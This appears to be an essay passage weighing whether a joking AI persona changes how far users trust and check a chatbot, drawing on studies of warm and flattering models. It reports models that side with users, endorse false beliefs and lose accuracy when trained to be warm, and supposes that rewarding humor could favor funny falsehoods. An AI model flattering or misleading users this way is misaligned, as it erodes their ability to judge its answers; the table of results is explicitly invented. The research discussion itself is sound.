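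The obvious way to measure how a playful persona affects trust is to give people either a joking or a serious assistant, have both make the same mistakes, and count how many mistakes people catch. No published experiment with a current chatbot seems to have done this. Researchers have studied flattering and warm assistants much more than joking ones.

Playfulness is different from flattery and warmth. A playful friend may tease someone about a bad idea that a flatterer would praise. Warmth and humor can also occur separately, as with a kind nurse who never jokes or a deadpan comedian who shows no warmth. Experiments on flattery and warmth are therefore relevant to a playful persona only if they show an effect that jokes might also have.

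Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied tone separately from agreement. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved toward the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view. The complimentary tone raised trust by increasing social presence, the sense of dealing with another person, although that sense is no evidence that the chatbot is right about cars. Jokes could plausibly raise trust in the same way.

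People considered the chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it combined compliments with agreement, probably because it seemed to be trying too hard. When the neutral chatbot came around to their opinion, it had the opposite effect. An obviously ingratiating manner may therefore be less dangerous than a restrained one. If this applies to jokes, a chatbot that jokes constantly might make people wary, while one that makes an occasional dry remark would gain more trust. Sun and Wang didn't test jokes, so this is only a guess.

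Flattery can also affect what people do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those whose model took their side became surer that they had been right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers about 9 percent higher and were more willing to use it again.

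In the other experiment, participants read a model's reply to someone else's conflict, and the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like. Flattery had the same effects in both styles, which suggests that the harm came from telling people they were right and didn't depend on a chatty manner. A playful assistant that tells someone they owe their sister an apology might therefore do less harm than a formal one that says no apology is needed.

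How much people say they trust an assistant can also differ from how accurate it is. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and tested how often it was right after a user kept pushing a wrong answer. It was right 81.9 percent of the time when instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 59.6 percent with no special instructions. But people who talked with the more accurate version rated it less trustworthy. They had discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day workweek, so they had little chance to notice its accuracy. Most users have similarly little chance to judge accuracy on most questions, so a survey showing that they trust a funny chatbot wouldn't show that their trust is justified.

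### Can a persona make a model less accurate?

A playful persona's jokes could mislead people even if the facts around them were correct, and the persona might also make a model's answers less accurate. The best-known evidence is about warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) further trained five models to give warmer answers. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

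The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so their training hadn't simply erased knowledge. Models that the researchers trained to be colder did not become less reliable in the same way. This makes it unlikely that just any change of style would have had the same effect.

A likely explanation is that warmth discourages a model from correcting people. Someone who is sad and wrong wants comfort, and a correction may hurt. Playfulness doesn't directly involve this conflict, since people often correct a friend with a joke. The results for warmth are therefore weak evidence that a playful model would make as many errors.

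But a playful persona can make a model less accurate. A false detail is often funnier than a true one, and punchlines usually leave out qualifiers such as "in most cases." If developers reward a model for being amusing but don't separately reward it for being right, training may favor funny falsehoods. A reward for playfulness also led OpenAI's models to mention goblins, though this misled no one.

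Researchers should be able to test this fairly easily by asking a model the same factual questions with and without an instruction to be playful, and having people mark which sentences in each answer make a serious claim. Scoring only the serious claims would show whether the persona made the model less accurate. Scoring the answers as users understand them would also count as errors any jokes they took literally and any true warnings they dismissed as jokes. If only the second score fell, the model's serious claims would be as accurate as before, and developers could fix much of the problem by changing where the model puts its jokes.

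Researchers should also test two versions of the instruction, one that asks for humor throughout and one that asks for it only where it can't obscure the answer. Without the second, they might blame playfulness for problems caused by a lack of tact.

### Does humor help people disagree?

A playful assistant could plausibly be safer than a solemn one. People tend to defer to authority, and a chatbot that writes like an encyclopedia sounds authoritative. When a chatbot jokes about its own mistakes, such as inventing a railway station, it reminds the user that it can be wrong. Joking may also make disagreement less awkward, because people find it easier to contradict someone who doesn't take themselves too seriously.

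Humor might also help when the assistant has to disagree with the user. Sun and Wang found that people felt more resistance to a chatbot that kept to its balanced view than to one that came around to theirs. Friends often get past such resistance by teasing. If a chatbot could do the same, it could correct people without first agreeing with them, and a playful persona would be an alternative to flattery.

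The case against a playful persona is that friends' banter rests on a shared history, while a chatbot can banter the same way with someone it has never encountered. The user may respond as they would to a friend, though the chatbot hasn't earned that closeness, and assume the things that usually come with friendship, such as goodwill and a reputation to lose. Sun and Wang's result for compliments supports part of this argument, since tone alone increased both social presence and trust.

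Banter also makes some questions harder to ask. A user who has been joking with an assistant for half an hour may feel like a spoilsport for asking for the source of a figure. And a chatbot that has joked about its mistakes may seem to have dealt with them.

Another weakness of the argument about fallibility is that users can learn from a self-mocking joke that the assistant makes mistakes, but not which answers are wrong. If the joke appears as often beside right answers as beside wrong ones, it doesn't help users tell them apart. Anthropic asks Claude to express uncertainty when it is uncertain, which is more useful than general modesty. A joke could also signal uncertainty, but only if the model made it when it was unsure and not otherwise.

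To see which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure how people treat right and wrong answers separately. Suppose that users accept 80 percent of a serious assistant's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. These are some invented results for a joking assistant that gives the same answers:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious assistant | 80 | 40 | 40 |
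| Jokes create general trust | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Jokes make people less careful | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Jokes remind people to check | 80 | 25 | 55 |

If half of the answers were wrong, people would accept more answers in total in the second and third rows than from the serious assistant, and a developer who measured only trust might prefer either. People in the last row would accept the fewest, although they would be the best at telling right answers from wrong ones.

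The worry about closeness currently has somewhat better support than the hope that humor makes people more willing to disagree, which is largely untested. Experiments have shown that a friendly tone can raise trust without any gain in accuracy, but they used compliments rather than humor. The effect of humor may also depend on the kind of joke. Self-mockery lowers the speaker's status, an in-joke creates closeness, and teasing can do either, so an experiment that only compared "humorous" with "neutral" might average out opposite effects.

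Developers can handle the riskiest cases before these results are in. When a user asks about a dose, a debt or a legal deadline, the assistant can give a plain answer first and keep any joke clearly separate. When the programmer with the unpaid rent asks how to fix the bug, the assistant can be as silly about it as the programmer likes, as long as the code works.
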